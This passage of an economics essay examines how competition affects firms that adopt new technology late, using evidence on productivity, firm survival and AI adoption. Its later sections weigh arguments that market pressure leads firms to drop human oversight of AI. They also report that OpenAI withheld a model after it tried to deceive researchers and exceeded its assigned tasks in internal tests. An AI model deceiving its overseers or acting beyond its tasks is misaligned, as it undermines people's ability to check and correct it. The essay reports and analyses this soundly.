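Yet independent stores lost market share slowly. Decker and colleagues report that single-store firms' share of retail sales and employment fell from a half to a third between 1977 and 2007. Their share went from equal to that of multi-store firms to half of it, a relative decline of about 2.3% a year, which is close to the slowest case in the earlier table on market shares. Existing independents lost share faster than this, because new ones kept opening and made up part of the remaining third.

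### Inefficient firms with loyal customers

Firms close when they stop making money, and an inefficient firm can still make money. Suppose two bakeries each spend $180 a day. The first bakes 100 loaves and sells them at $2.00 each, for a profit of $20. The second bakes only 80 but sells them at $2.75 each, because its customers like the bread or live nearby, for a profit of $40. The second bakery is 20% less productive measured by physical output, but 10% more productive measured by sales, which most studies use.

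In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson separated the effects of efficiency and demand on business survival by studying industries whose records gave both quantities and prices. Efficient producers charged lower prices, and both efficiency and strong demand helped a business survive. Earlier studies had mixed these effects together and so underestimated both.

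A non-adopter with strong demand can therefore last a long time, like the second bakery. But if a firm's customers have no particular reason to stay, inefficiency puts it in more danger than the usual estimates suggest.

Customers may also stay because switching is expensive. Syverson (2004) uses the example of manufactured ice, which is much the same from every plant but costly to transport. Syverson found smaller productivity gaps between producers in industries whose customers could switch suppliers more easily, which is consistent with competition removing the weakest producers.

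### How weakly sales follow productivity

In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) used data on manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to test whether productive firms take sales from less productive ones. They found only a weak relationship between a firm's productivity and its growth in all four countries, which means that λ in the replicator equation is small.

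Changes in a firm's relative productivity affected its growth more than the level did. This may be because a firm that has just fallen behind still has customers who won't tolerate its prices, while a firm that has always been somewhat inefficient has found customers who will. This suggests that non-adopters may be in more danger while rivals are switching than in the years afterward. Selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms, but still weak.

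Efficient firms may keep their profits rather than use them to grow. *Corporate performances and market selection* (Secchi 2010) examined large samples of Italian and French industrial firms and found that differences in efficiency led to lasting differences in profit. Growth had a much weaker link, if any, to either productivity or profit, so many profitable firms don't expand as Friedman's argument requires.

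### From productivity to ten-year survival

Studies of closures find a clearer effect. More productive businesses are more likely to survive, a result Syverson calls robust in nearly every country, period and industry.

Decker and colleagues estimated how much more likely less productive plants are to close, using about two million yearly records of American manufacturing plants between 1981 and 2010. At the beginning of the period, a plant outside high-tech industries that was about 31% less productive than average (one standard deviation) was more likely to close within a year than the average plant. The difference was about 1.7 percentage points if its firm was at least five years old, and 3.3 points if the firm was younger.

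They also studied firms across most of the private economy from the late 1990s, using sales per worker, a cruder measure because a firm with more machines needs fewer workers. Among older firms outside high-tech industries, one with half the average sales per worker was initially about 5 percentage points more likely to close within a year. Among younger firms, the difference was about 8 points.

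*Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level* (Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis, 2024) reports both the average exit rate and the effect of performance on exit, which together allow an estimate of survival over a decade. In the 1980s, 10.0% of manufacturing plants closed each year, and the coefficient linking exit to performance was −0.081. A plant performing 10% below average was therefore about 0.9 percentage points more likely to close each year. In the 2000s, 8.3% of plants closed each year, and the coefficient was −0.059.

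The table applies these figures to a plant 10% below average and to plants at the two ends of Syverson's productivity gap. It assumes the gap is symmetrical and each plant keeps its position for ten years.

| Plant's productivity | Yearly exit rate, 1980s | Open after ten years | Yearly exit rate, 2000s | Open after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 7.4% | 47% | 6.4% | 52% |
| Average | 10.0% | 35% | 8.3% | 42% |
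| 10% below average | 10.9% | 32% | 8.9% | 39% |
| 10th percentile | 12.6% | 26% | 10.2% | 34% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is large, at 21 percentage points in the 1980s and 18 in the 2000s, but a quarter to a third of the plants in the bottom row are still open after ten years. Their highest exit rate, 12.6%, is less than a quarter of the 54% needed for rapid closure. Missing one technology might leave a plant roughly 10% less productive than average, and such a plant is only about three percentage points less likely than an average one to survive the decade.

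Few plants keep the same productivity rank for ten years. If each plant keeps 70% of its productivity gap from the average from one year to the next, about 38% of plants that began at the 90th percentile in the 1980s would survive ten years, compared with 32% of those that began at the 10th. The difference is about 6 points, rather than the 21 points expected if plants never changed rank, because most of the risk of closing comes from staying behind. A firm that adopts a technology three years late therefore runs a much smaller risk than one that never adopts it.

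These estimates are rough. Cooper and colleagues' measure of performance reflects demand as well as efficiency, so its spread may differ from Syverson's. The estimates may also overstate how much low productivity raises the risk of closure, because an owner who has already decided to close may let the machines and staff run down, which lowers productivity. Errors in the productivity figures have the opposite effect.

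### American markets have become slower to respond

Productivity has become less closely linked to survival and growth since the 1980s. The table gives Decker and colleagues' estimates of how many percentage points faster employment grew over the next year at a plant one standard deviation more productive than its industry's average than at a plant of average productivity. A closure counts as a loss of all the plant's jobs.

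| Type of plant | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech, firm under five years old | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| High-tech, older firm | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Other manufacturing, firm under five years old | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Other manufacturing, older firm | just over 5 | just over 5 | about 5 |

Among young high-tech firms, productivity mattered most in the 1990s, when computers and the internet were spreading quickly. Low-productivity plants at these firms also became more likely to close in that decade, then less likely after 2000. Market selection can therefore speed up during a technological boom, at least among young firms in the industries closest to the technology. It did not speed up in the rest of manufacturing, where most potential non-adopters were.

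The productivity gap between firms can also widen when markets remove the weakest ones more slowly. Decker and colleagues found that differences in output per worker between firms in the same American industry had grown since the late 1990s. Faster closure of the weakest firms should have narrowed the gap, unless the most productive firms were pulling further ahead.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that the later period includes the severe recession of 2008 and 2009, while the earlier one has nothing comparable. Decker and colleagues adjusted for changes in each state's unemployment, but this may not capture every effect of a financial crisis. Figures on job turnover suggest that the recession was not the main cause. The jobs that American businesses added and cut each year equaled 33.3% of employment in the 1980s and 29.7% between 2001 and 2010. Cooper and colleagues put the average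 for 2000 to 2019 at 27.3%, so the rate must have fallen further after the recession.

Researchers disagree about the reason. Cooper and colleagues tested several explanations against records of American manufacturing plants and concluded that hiring and dismissing workers had become more expensive. When expanding costs more, a productive plant takes fewer customers from a weak one. The team estimates that these higher costs reduced manufacturing's productivity growth by about 8 percentage points in the 2000s.

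*Declining Job Reallocation in Europe* (Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues, 2025) found a similar slowdown in 19 European countries, where job turnover fell by an average of 21%. In many of these countries, firms' hiring also became less responsive to productivity. But detailed records from German manufacturing, including the prices of individual products, suggested a different cause. When German firms became more productive, they increasingly raised their profit margins instead of passing the savings on to customers. More productive firms also tended to use methods that needed less labor.

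If expansion is expensive, a productive rival grows slowly but may still undercut a laggard's prices. If the rival instead keeps its gains as profit, it doesn't cut prices either, so the laggard can go on covering its costs. The evidence for this second explanation is weaker for closures, because Biondi and colleagues' measure of job turnover leaves out firms that open or close.

### Young laggards and firms kept alive by credit

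The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, studied the bottom 40% of firms by productivity in *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants*. These firms were younger and smaller on average than the rest, and the younger ones caught up faster. A laggard is therefore often a small startup still learning its trade rather than an old company that refuses to change. Catching up took longer in industries that relied heavily on digital technology and skilled workers, where a firm can buy software but lack people who know how to use it.

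Other weak firms survive because their lenders let them. Economists call an old firm that persistently struggles to pay the interest on its debts a zombie. Suppose such a firm owes its bank $5 million and makes $200,000 a year before interest. At an interest rate of 8%, its interest is $400,000 a year, which it can't pay. At 3%, its interest is $150,000, and it has $50,000 left over. The bank may also extend a bad loan because calling it in would mean recording a loss immediately.

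The OECD's *The Walking Dead* found that zombie firms had become more common since the mid-2000s and held a larger share of resources. Between 2003 and 2013, healthy firms invested less and added fewer workers in industries where zombies held more of the capital. Zombies keep workers, premises and customers that better firms could otherwise have, which makes it harder for new firms to start and grow. Some of this pattern could instead come from poor sales in shrinking industries, which would discourage investment and leave more firms unable to pay their debts.

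According to *Fear the walking dead*, another OECD paper, the least productive zombie firms tend to close and the most productive tend to recover, but a zombie firm's productivity has to fall much lower than an ordinary firm's before it closes. Bankruptcy law contributes to this. *Insolvency regimes, zombie firms and capital reallocation* found large differences between countries in how easily a failing firm can close or reorganize. A firm with old equipment could therefore last years longer in one country than in another.

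These studies classify firms by their debts and don't record which technologies they use. A zombie may have bought modern machines with loans it can't repay, as the Hardesty brothers may have done with their steam engine. A non-adopter with no debt can't be classified as a zombie.

The Bank of Korea estimated in an analysis published on June 15, 2026, that South Korea's total value added would rise by 0.35% if a quarter of its weak "zombie" firms closed (Park, 2026, *Exiting 25% of 'Zombie' Firms Could Boost Total Economic Value-Added by 0.35%*). Unlike earlier studies, the analysis included small companies not subject to outside audits.

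## Surveys and company data on AI adoption so far

A plant that is 10% less productive than average is only slightly more likely to close. Applying that result to AI requires knowing how many firms don't use AI and how much less productive that makes them.

The latest figures from the Census Bureau's regular business survey show that 25.0% of American businesses use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a December article in Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) put the rate of use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, but growth in use has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees.

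### Why the estimates differ so much

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census survey with a survey of individual workers and an Atlanta Fed survey of executives. Gallup also polls employees. For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at organizations around the world.

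| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that use AI in any function (Census) | Late 2026 | 25% |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| US workers whose firms use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
| Organizations that use AI in at least one function (McKinsey) | May and June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

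Allen thinks the results differ mainly because of whom each survey counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up less than 1% of firms but employ 56% of workers. If 70% of these large firms and 17% of all others used AI, only about 17% of firms would use it, but 47% of workers would be at a firm that does.

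Weighting explains less of the gap than this example suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Census data for the winter of 2025 to 2026, the AI adoption rate was 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by workforce size. Weighting therefore explains 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure of 18% and the executives' 78%.

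Much of the remaining difference between the surveys probably comes from how they word their questions. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services." It now asks about any business function, and the new wording more than doubled the reported rate in manufacturing. The executives' survey lists technologies to tick, including robots and machine learning, so it can count a firm whose manager wouldn't have thought to call it an AI user. Allen adds that senior executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

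### Most use is still shallow

Few firms have rebuilt their work around AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Gallup found that 16% of employees used AI daily in the third quarter of 2026, up from 8% in mid-2025. Daily users were still less than a third of the employees who used AI at all.

Before chatbots, too, far more businesses used some AI than used it heavily. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed a 2021 Census survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. They found that 22.8% used some AI, but the rate was far lower when they accounted for how much of each plant's work relied on it.

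In McKinsey's survey, 44% of the organizations that used AI said they were scaling it across the enterprise. Only about a quarter said they had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, which is closer to Mark Cuban's stricter standard. Large companies are more likely to do each and make up over a third of the sample, so the shares among ordinary businesses are surely lower.

### Small average gains

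*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%. Executives expected a further gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.3%.

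These averages depend partly on how the researchers coded the answers. They counted any gain above 5% as 7.5%, so a firm whose productivity had risen by 50% would count the same as one with a 6% gain. The executives also had to separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed at their firms.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, the executives said AI had raised labor productivity by 1.8% in 2025. But their estimates of how AI had changed revenue and employment implied gains of only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that some benefits, such as better quality, had not yet raised revenue.

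In McKinsey's survey, which is more recent, 37% of respondents in 2026 said AI had contributed to their organization's operating profit, essentially the same share as in 2025. Only 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of this group had redesigned their work, compared with a quarter of the others. Self-selection could explain some of that difference.

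If the average gain expected over three years, 1.4%, became a permanent productivity gap, it would have little effect on closures. Estimates by Cooper and colleagues for American manufacturing plants in the 2000s imply that a plant 1.4% less productive than average is less than a tenth of a percentage point more likely to close each year. But 12% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected a gain of more than 5%. A competitor of one of their firms could fall about as far behind as a mill that lacked steam or electricity. Even then, its yearly risk of closing would rise by only about half a percentage point.

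### Why faster coding produced fewer extra releases

Software firms should be among the first to benefit, because AI is especially good at writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated increase in output after a developer adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

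| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Saved sets of code changes | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Finished releases | 30% |

The gains shrink because people still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version of their model with one step, output Y depends on code X and human effort H, which matter equally at the start:

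Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If X and H both start at 1, then Y is 1. If code rises to 2.8 times its original level and human effort stays the same, Y rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A software firm without AI coding tools may therefore lag much less in finished products than in code. This would change if AI did more of the reviewing and releasing.

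The extra output hasn't yet led to more use by customers either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in the total use of new apps in their first three months. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where some of the gains may be.

### Losses before gains in American manufacturing

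Adopting AI can also make a firm less productive for a time. *The Productivity J-Curve*, a 2021 paper by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, argued that general-purpose technologies tend to lower measured productivity before they raise it, because firms must first spend time and money reorganizing. A graph of productivity over time therefore looks like the letter J.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for this path in Census data on manufacturers. The data on adoption end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the AI they cover includes machine vision and other industrial uses. Total factor productivity was 1.3% lower in plants whose use of AI was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for size, equipment, management and other technology.

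Self-selection should make adopters look better than they are, so the true loss may have been larger. To address this, McElheran and colleagues used differences in whether plant managers said a lack of AI expertise had held them back, and estimated a loss of 44%. They caution that this estimate applies only to plants whose decision depended on having that expertise, and not to digitally advanced firms. It could also be wrong if AI expertise goes with other strengths or weaknesses that the adjustments miss.

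The losses came mainly from older plants. About half of their productivity loss was associated with abandoning management routines that had worked well, such as tracking production targets. Plants using more AI also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. These changes suggest that the disruption was real and not just an effect of statistics that leave out investment in new ways of working.

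Early adopters did better later. Among younger plants, greater use of AI was associated with about 2% more growth in labor productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% more employment growth, while the sector's employment fell by 1.5%. But McElheran and colleagues measured this growth only among businesses that survived. If the initial dip forced some adopters to close, the later gains would overstate the average result of adopting. Adoption could then raise the risk of closure at first and lower it afterward, as it may have done with steam engines.

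Larger companies seem to have had an easier time with AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson used job advertisements and résumés to measure how many AI workers American listed companies employed in the 2010s, before chatbots. Companies that invested more in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value. The growth came mainly from new products and was concentrated among the largest companies, which had the data and specialists to use AI well. Many of the plants in the Census survey lacked both. The study doesn't show how much of the extra sales came at the expense of competitors, as happened when firms in Spain and France adopted robots.

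### What is known about AI and firm survival

No published study appears to have compared closure rates between businesses that use AI and otherwise similar ones that don't. The closest evidence comes from a website that sells stock images, the ready-made pictures that companies license for advertisements and articles.

In December 2022 the site began allowing artists to sell AI-generated images if they labeled them. It still banned such images in some markets, partly because of legal concerns about brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared the two kinds of markets. Where the site allowed AI, the number of active sellers each month rose by 88%, while the number selling images made without AI fell by 23%. Total sales rose by 39%, but sales of images made without AI fell substantially.

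The quality of the remaining non-AI images improved, so the artists who left seem to have been the weaker ones. Artists who sold pictures of people were better protected, because such pictures need a legal release from the person shown, which is harder to provide for an AI image. In small niche markets, by contrast, production shifted almost entirely to AI.

A fall of 23% is large, but it doesn't show how many sellers went out of business, because a photographer can stop uploading pictures to the site and still shoot weddings. Some sellers also took up AI, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and any who stopped making images without it would have added to the fall. The site charges the same price for every image, so an artist without AI couldn't keep customers by charging less.

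Established artists kept most of the market on a Chinese website for commissioned artwork after someone leaked a powerful image generator that was especially good at anime. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) reports that average prices for anime-style images fell by 64% relative to other styles, while orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%. The price and order figures together would imply that revenue fell by about 20%, so the three estimates must average over artists or orders in different ways.

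Yao Lu, Gordon Phillips and Jia Yang studied closures directly in a 2024 working paper on cloud computing and AI in China. Cloud computing, which lets firms rent computing power over the internet, increased both openings and closures. AI had no effect on openings and reduced closures and mergers, mainly among large firms. The paper compares industries by their exposure to each technology, so it doesn't show whether firms without AI closed more often than their competitors. The results suggest that AI may have protected large incumbents, while cheap rented computing helped newcomers.

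Some evidence suggests that AI is helping people start businesses. Allen cites research that found a jump in AI-related business formation in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. Yotzov and colleagues note that American business formation has been well above its pre-pandemic rate since 2021 and has risen further since early 2025. The boom began before AI chatbots existed, so they can't have started it, but they may have contributed to the recent rise.

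Official statistics would be slow to show a wave of closures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics waits a year before counting a closure as permanent, so it can't yet confirm any permanent closures from the summer of 2026.

The Census Bureau could directly test whether firms that don't use AI close more often by linking its AI survey to its own records of closures. Each round of the survey in late 2025 drew about 20,000 replies, roughly 3,600 of them from AI users. By the earlier calculation, following the firms from one round for a year would be about enough to detect a moderately higher closure rate among non-adopters.

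Firms choose whether to use AI, which could bias the results in either direction. Yotzov and colleagues found that firms using AI were more productive than others but also younger.

### An AI company that failed

Companies built around AI can go bankrupt too. Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, was once worth more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In December the company said that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running.

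Under the rule Goldfarb and colleagues used for dot-coms, Character.AI would count as a survivor if the buyer kept the service going, even though the bid was about 3% of the company's former value. Investors and customers could therefore disagree about whether the company had died. One case can't show how often AI companies fail, but Character.AI had legal troubles that using more AI would not have solved.

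### How AI's costs compare with those of earlier technologies

AI is much cheaper to start using than steam was. In a survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median company had 118 employees and $46 million in revenue. Median planned spending on AI for 2026 was $35,000, less than 0.1% of that revenue, though this median includes companies that planned to spend nothing. By comparison, the fixed cost of running a steam mill was about 30% of the median mill's sales.

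| Technology | Cost of starting | What an established firm gives up | Reorganization needed for the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in a flour or lumber mill | High | Wheel, dam and pond | Little |
| Purchased electricity in a factory | Low for a motor, higher for rewiring | Engine and shafts | New factory layout |
| Computers in a factory | Moderate, one machine at a time | Little | Varied |
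| AI | Low for subscriptions, high for custom systems | Little equipment, but some working routines | New ways of dividing and checking work |

Four years after ChatGPT's release, only a quarter of American businesses use AI, even by the Census Bureau's broader definition. In a simulation by Hornbeck and colleagues, a technology this cheap to install reached nearly half of firms within a year. Companies face other obstacles besides price. Of those that had not invested in AI by late 2025, 42% told Baslandze and colleagues that the technology was too immature, and 36% said their workers weren't trained to use it.

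Using AI extensively also costs far more than a subscription. The average planned spending in the same survey was $8.3 million, because a few large companies were spending heavily on hardware and their own tools. If proprietary tools provide most of the advantage, small firms could have the same trouble catching up as a regional retailer that can't buy Amazon's software.

AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold (92%) a year. In the milling model, the price of installing steam fell by 79% over the entire transition.

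A falling price can make it sensible to wait. If a task costs $100,000 a year to run with AI today and the price falls at Epoch AI's rate, the same task will cost about $7,700 next year. A firm that expects less than $92,000 in benefits from starting now would save money by waiting, as long as it doesn't lose customers or useful experience.

Firms' actual bills may not fall this way, because they use more AI as it gets cheaper. McKinsey's Michael Chui says use of tokens (the units of text by which suppliers charge) has grown faster than their price has fallen. A fifth of respondents to McKinsey's survey said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI.

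Waiting also doesn't shorten the time a firm needs to reorganize. A firm that starts two years after its competitor can buy better software for less, but if both need three years to redesign their work, it will finish two years later unless it can copy what the competitor learned. Until then, its risk depends on how much the competitor gains from the new way of working and whether customers notice.

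## What the history implies about pressure to deploy AI

A firm that has to adopt AI to survive could still adopt it carefully. Some researchers who worry about AI doubt that competition will allow this. They expect companies to hand decisions to AI systems, and then stop checking those decisions, before anyone can show that the systems are safe.

### The argument in five steps

The argument appears in Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). In order, its steps are:

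1. Firms that use AI gain a large advantage. Hendrycks expects AI to become cheaper, more efficient and more reliable than human labor. Kulveit and colleagues add that a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train.
2. Markets act on this advantage quickly, as investors move their money to AI-driven firms that can grow faster.
3. Firms that hold back can't recover. Hendrycks writes that companies resisting the trend "will simply be outcompeted."
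4. Keeping up means giving AI more authority and checking it less. In Hendrycks's account, people check the AI's work carefully at first, but after months or years without a mistake, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency." Kulveit and colleagues think companies that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that give up control.
5. Firms therefore deploy AI even when they think it is unsafe. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes strong pressure to replace people and reduce oversight "despite the potential harms."

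Hendrycks tells the story of disappearing oversight as speculative fiction, but argues that competition makes something like it likely.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with most of this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations change slowly. They also think that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They write that companies do sometimes compete by neglecting safety, but that regulators know how to fix this old problem.

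### How the steps compare with past technologies

Earlier technologies gave adopters a moderate advantage. Steam and electricity each cut unit costs by less than 10% in the mills that researchers studied, and executives expect AI to bring a smaller gain than that over the next few years. AI could bring a much larger advantage if it becomes able to do most of a firm's work, and we can't rule that out from the history.

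Firms that fell behind usually didn't fail quickly. Water mills outlasted steam mills, and a modern American factory 10% less productive than average was only slightly more likely to close. Firms disappeared faster in the tire and hard disk industries, where customers stopped wanting the old product.

Firms that adopted late could often catch up if they could buy the new technology. Many American factories that were slow to computerize did so within a few years. Small travel agencies and independent grocers had a harder time because they lacked a national business or a supply network, not just a technology they could buy.

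A firm that is slow to use AI therefore probably has years to respond, unless AI replaces its product or requires a scale the firm can't reach. But the history is weak evidence on whether competition will make firms careless with AI, because the studies measured whether a firm had a technology, not how safely it used it.

### Adopting AI and cutting back on oversight

Suppose two insurers buy the same AI system for handling claims. One lets it pay small claims and sends the rest to staff, while the other lets it decide every claim. A survey would count both as adopters. If the system lowers costs by 10% and the staff's checks add back 2 percentage points, the careful insurer's costs are 8% below those of an insurer without AI and about 2% above its rival's. If the figures for factories also hold for insurers, that 2% disadvantage would raise the careful insurer's yearly risk of closing by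 only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Oversight can limit output far more when checking is the bottleneck. In the simple model of software production described earlier, 2.8 times as much code raises finished output by only 24%, because human effort stays the same. Suppose all of that effort is checking, and staff skip a third of the checks, so the same hours cover 50% more work. Output then rises by 80% instead. The calculation ignores the harm from the extra mistakes, but it shows why a manager would be tempted to skip checks. The more work AI can do, the more a firm gains by not checking it. This supports the arguments of Hendrycks and of Kulveit and colleagues better than anything in the record of past technologies does.

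Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the point. They write that if a person must approve every action, the firm loses most of the benefit of automation, and either the reviewer approves actions without really checking them or the firm loses to "a less safe solution." But they think companies can use less demanding controls, such as auditing a system before using it, monitoring it and calling in a person only when something looks wrong, limiting the data and accounts it can reach, and installing automatic shutoffs. The two sides therefore agree that the strictest oversight is hard to sustain in a competitive market, but disagree about whether less demanding controls will be good enough for very capable systems.

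They also draw different conclusions from a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring that an AI system has to do well at minor tasks before a firm trusts it with important ones. In Hendrycks's story, firms stop checking because the record is good. A good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If a system makes 1,000 decisions without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A firm that makes 100,000 such decisions a year could then face 300 serious errors.

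Companies sometimes lose a business because they are careless about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars and believe that safety helped determine which ones succeeded. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla faced lawsuits, and it was still unclear how much its approach would hurt the company.

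Four companies are a small sample, and a car crash is unusually easy to trace to the company that made the car. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. Its harms are hard to trace to any one product, and companies arguably neglected safety as they competed for attention. An insurer's wrongly rejected claims may be more like social media's harms than like a car crash, because each customer sees only their own.

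### A safety rule for every passenger steamboat

Narayanan and Kapoor say that American companies in meatpacking, mining, aviation, garment making and steamboats competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore much of the cost of accidents. They think such a race ends once regulation makes the companies bear that cost. Steamboats are a useful test because good figures exist for both accidents and traffic. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) studies boats on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860.

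Many boiler explosions happened because crews kept up steam while a steamboat was stopped at a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, which stopped with the boat, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Crews could let the pressure drop instead, but they would lose time building it up again at every stop. In the years before 1852, many owners installed a separate "doctor pump" that kept working at the dock, so crews could save that time without letting the boilers run low on water.

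Congress first regulated steamboats in 1838, but the law was weak. According to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, the 1852 law set precise standards for boilers and operating pressures and required operators of passenger steamboats to have licenses. It also barred officials from issuing papers to passenger steamboats that did not comply. The table, calculated from figures in Langlois and colleagues, shows what happened to safety and the size of the industry.

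| Period | Boiler explosions per billion person-miles | Steamboat tonnage in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| 1825 to 1830 | 54 | 25,000 |
| 1831 to 1838 | 20 | 69,000 |
| 1839 to 1852 | 9 | 161,000 |
| 1853 to 1860 | 2 | 207,000 |

Langlois and colleagues conclude that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, while the 1838 law did not. Explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853. But boilers had been getting safer for decades, partly because of better equipment and greater experience, so the law accounts for only part of the improvement. Competition evidently had not prevented owners from improving safety.

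The steamboat industry kept growing under the new rules. Tonnage rose by 30% in the five years before the law and again in the five years after it, although growth in passenger travel slowed from 55% to 39%. Small owners don't seem to have disappeared either, since the share of boats with a single owner rose from 17% in 1840 to 27% in 1860. These figures don't show how many owners went out of business, and a growing market could have hidden some failures. But an owner who paid for a safer boiler no longer had to fear competition from passenger boats with cheaper ones, because they had to meet the same standard.

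Companies often predict that safety rules will destroy them. In the 1970s, industry critics said a strict limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical used in plastics, would mean "liquidation of a major industry," according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*. The project says a 1995 government report found that this rule and another on cotton dust cost far less than opponents had predicted. The project collects failed predictions by opponents of regulation, so its examples don't show how often such warnings prove right.

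The report it cites, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), says the cotton dust rule cut the share of textile workers with crippling lung disease from 20% to about 1%. It also criticizes the workplace safety agency for not systematically studying what its rules did after they took effect. That is one reason it is hard to find out how many firms a safety rule has closed.

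### Companies that build AI

The history of factories and shops is a better guide to companies that use AI than to those that build it. A bakery with an old AI system can still sell bread, but an AI company with an old model is selling an outdated product. The AI company is closer to a firm that made only 5.25-inch hard disks. If the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, the cost of matching a developer's product will fall by about a third in any two months that the developer doesn't improve it. Many customers can also change suppliers without replacing any equipment.

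The pressure on builders is therefore probably much greater than the pressure on users, but it doesn't always lead them to release a model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. Its decision to hold the model back is the opposite of what the five-step argument predicts.

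But the decision may have harmed OpenAI little. Gangwar notes that the company had launched three other models that month, so it still had new products to sell. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. A company with nothing new to sell, or one running out of money, might have chosen differently.

The case is also weak evidence because outsiders mostly learn about decisions that companies announce, and can't count the models released despite similar doubts. And customers don't want a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, so caution may also have been profitable. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but the company's own safety staff considered dangerous.

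### When the pressure is only believed

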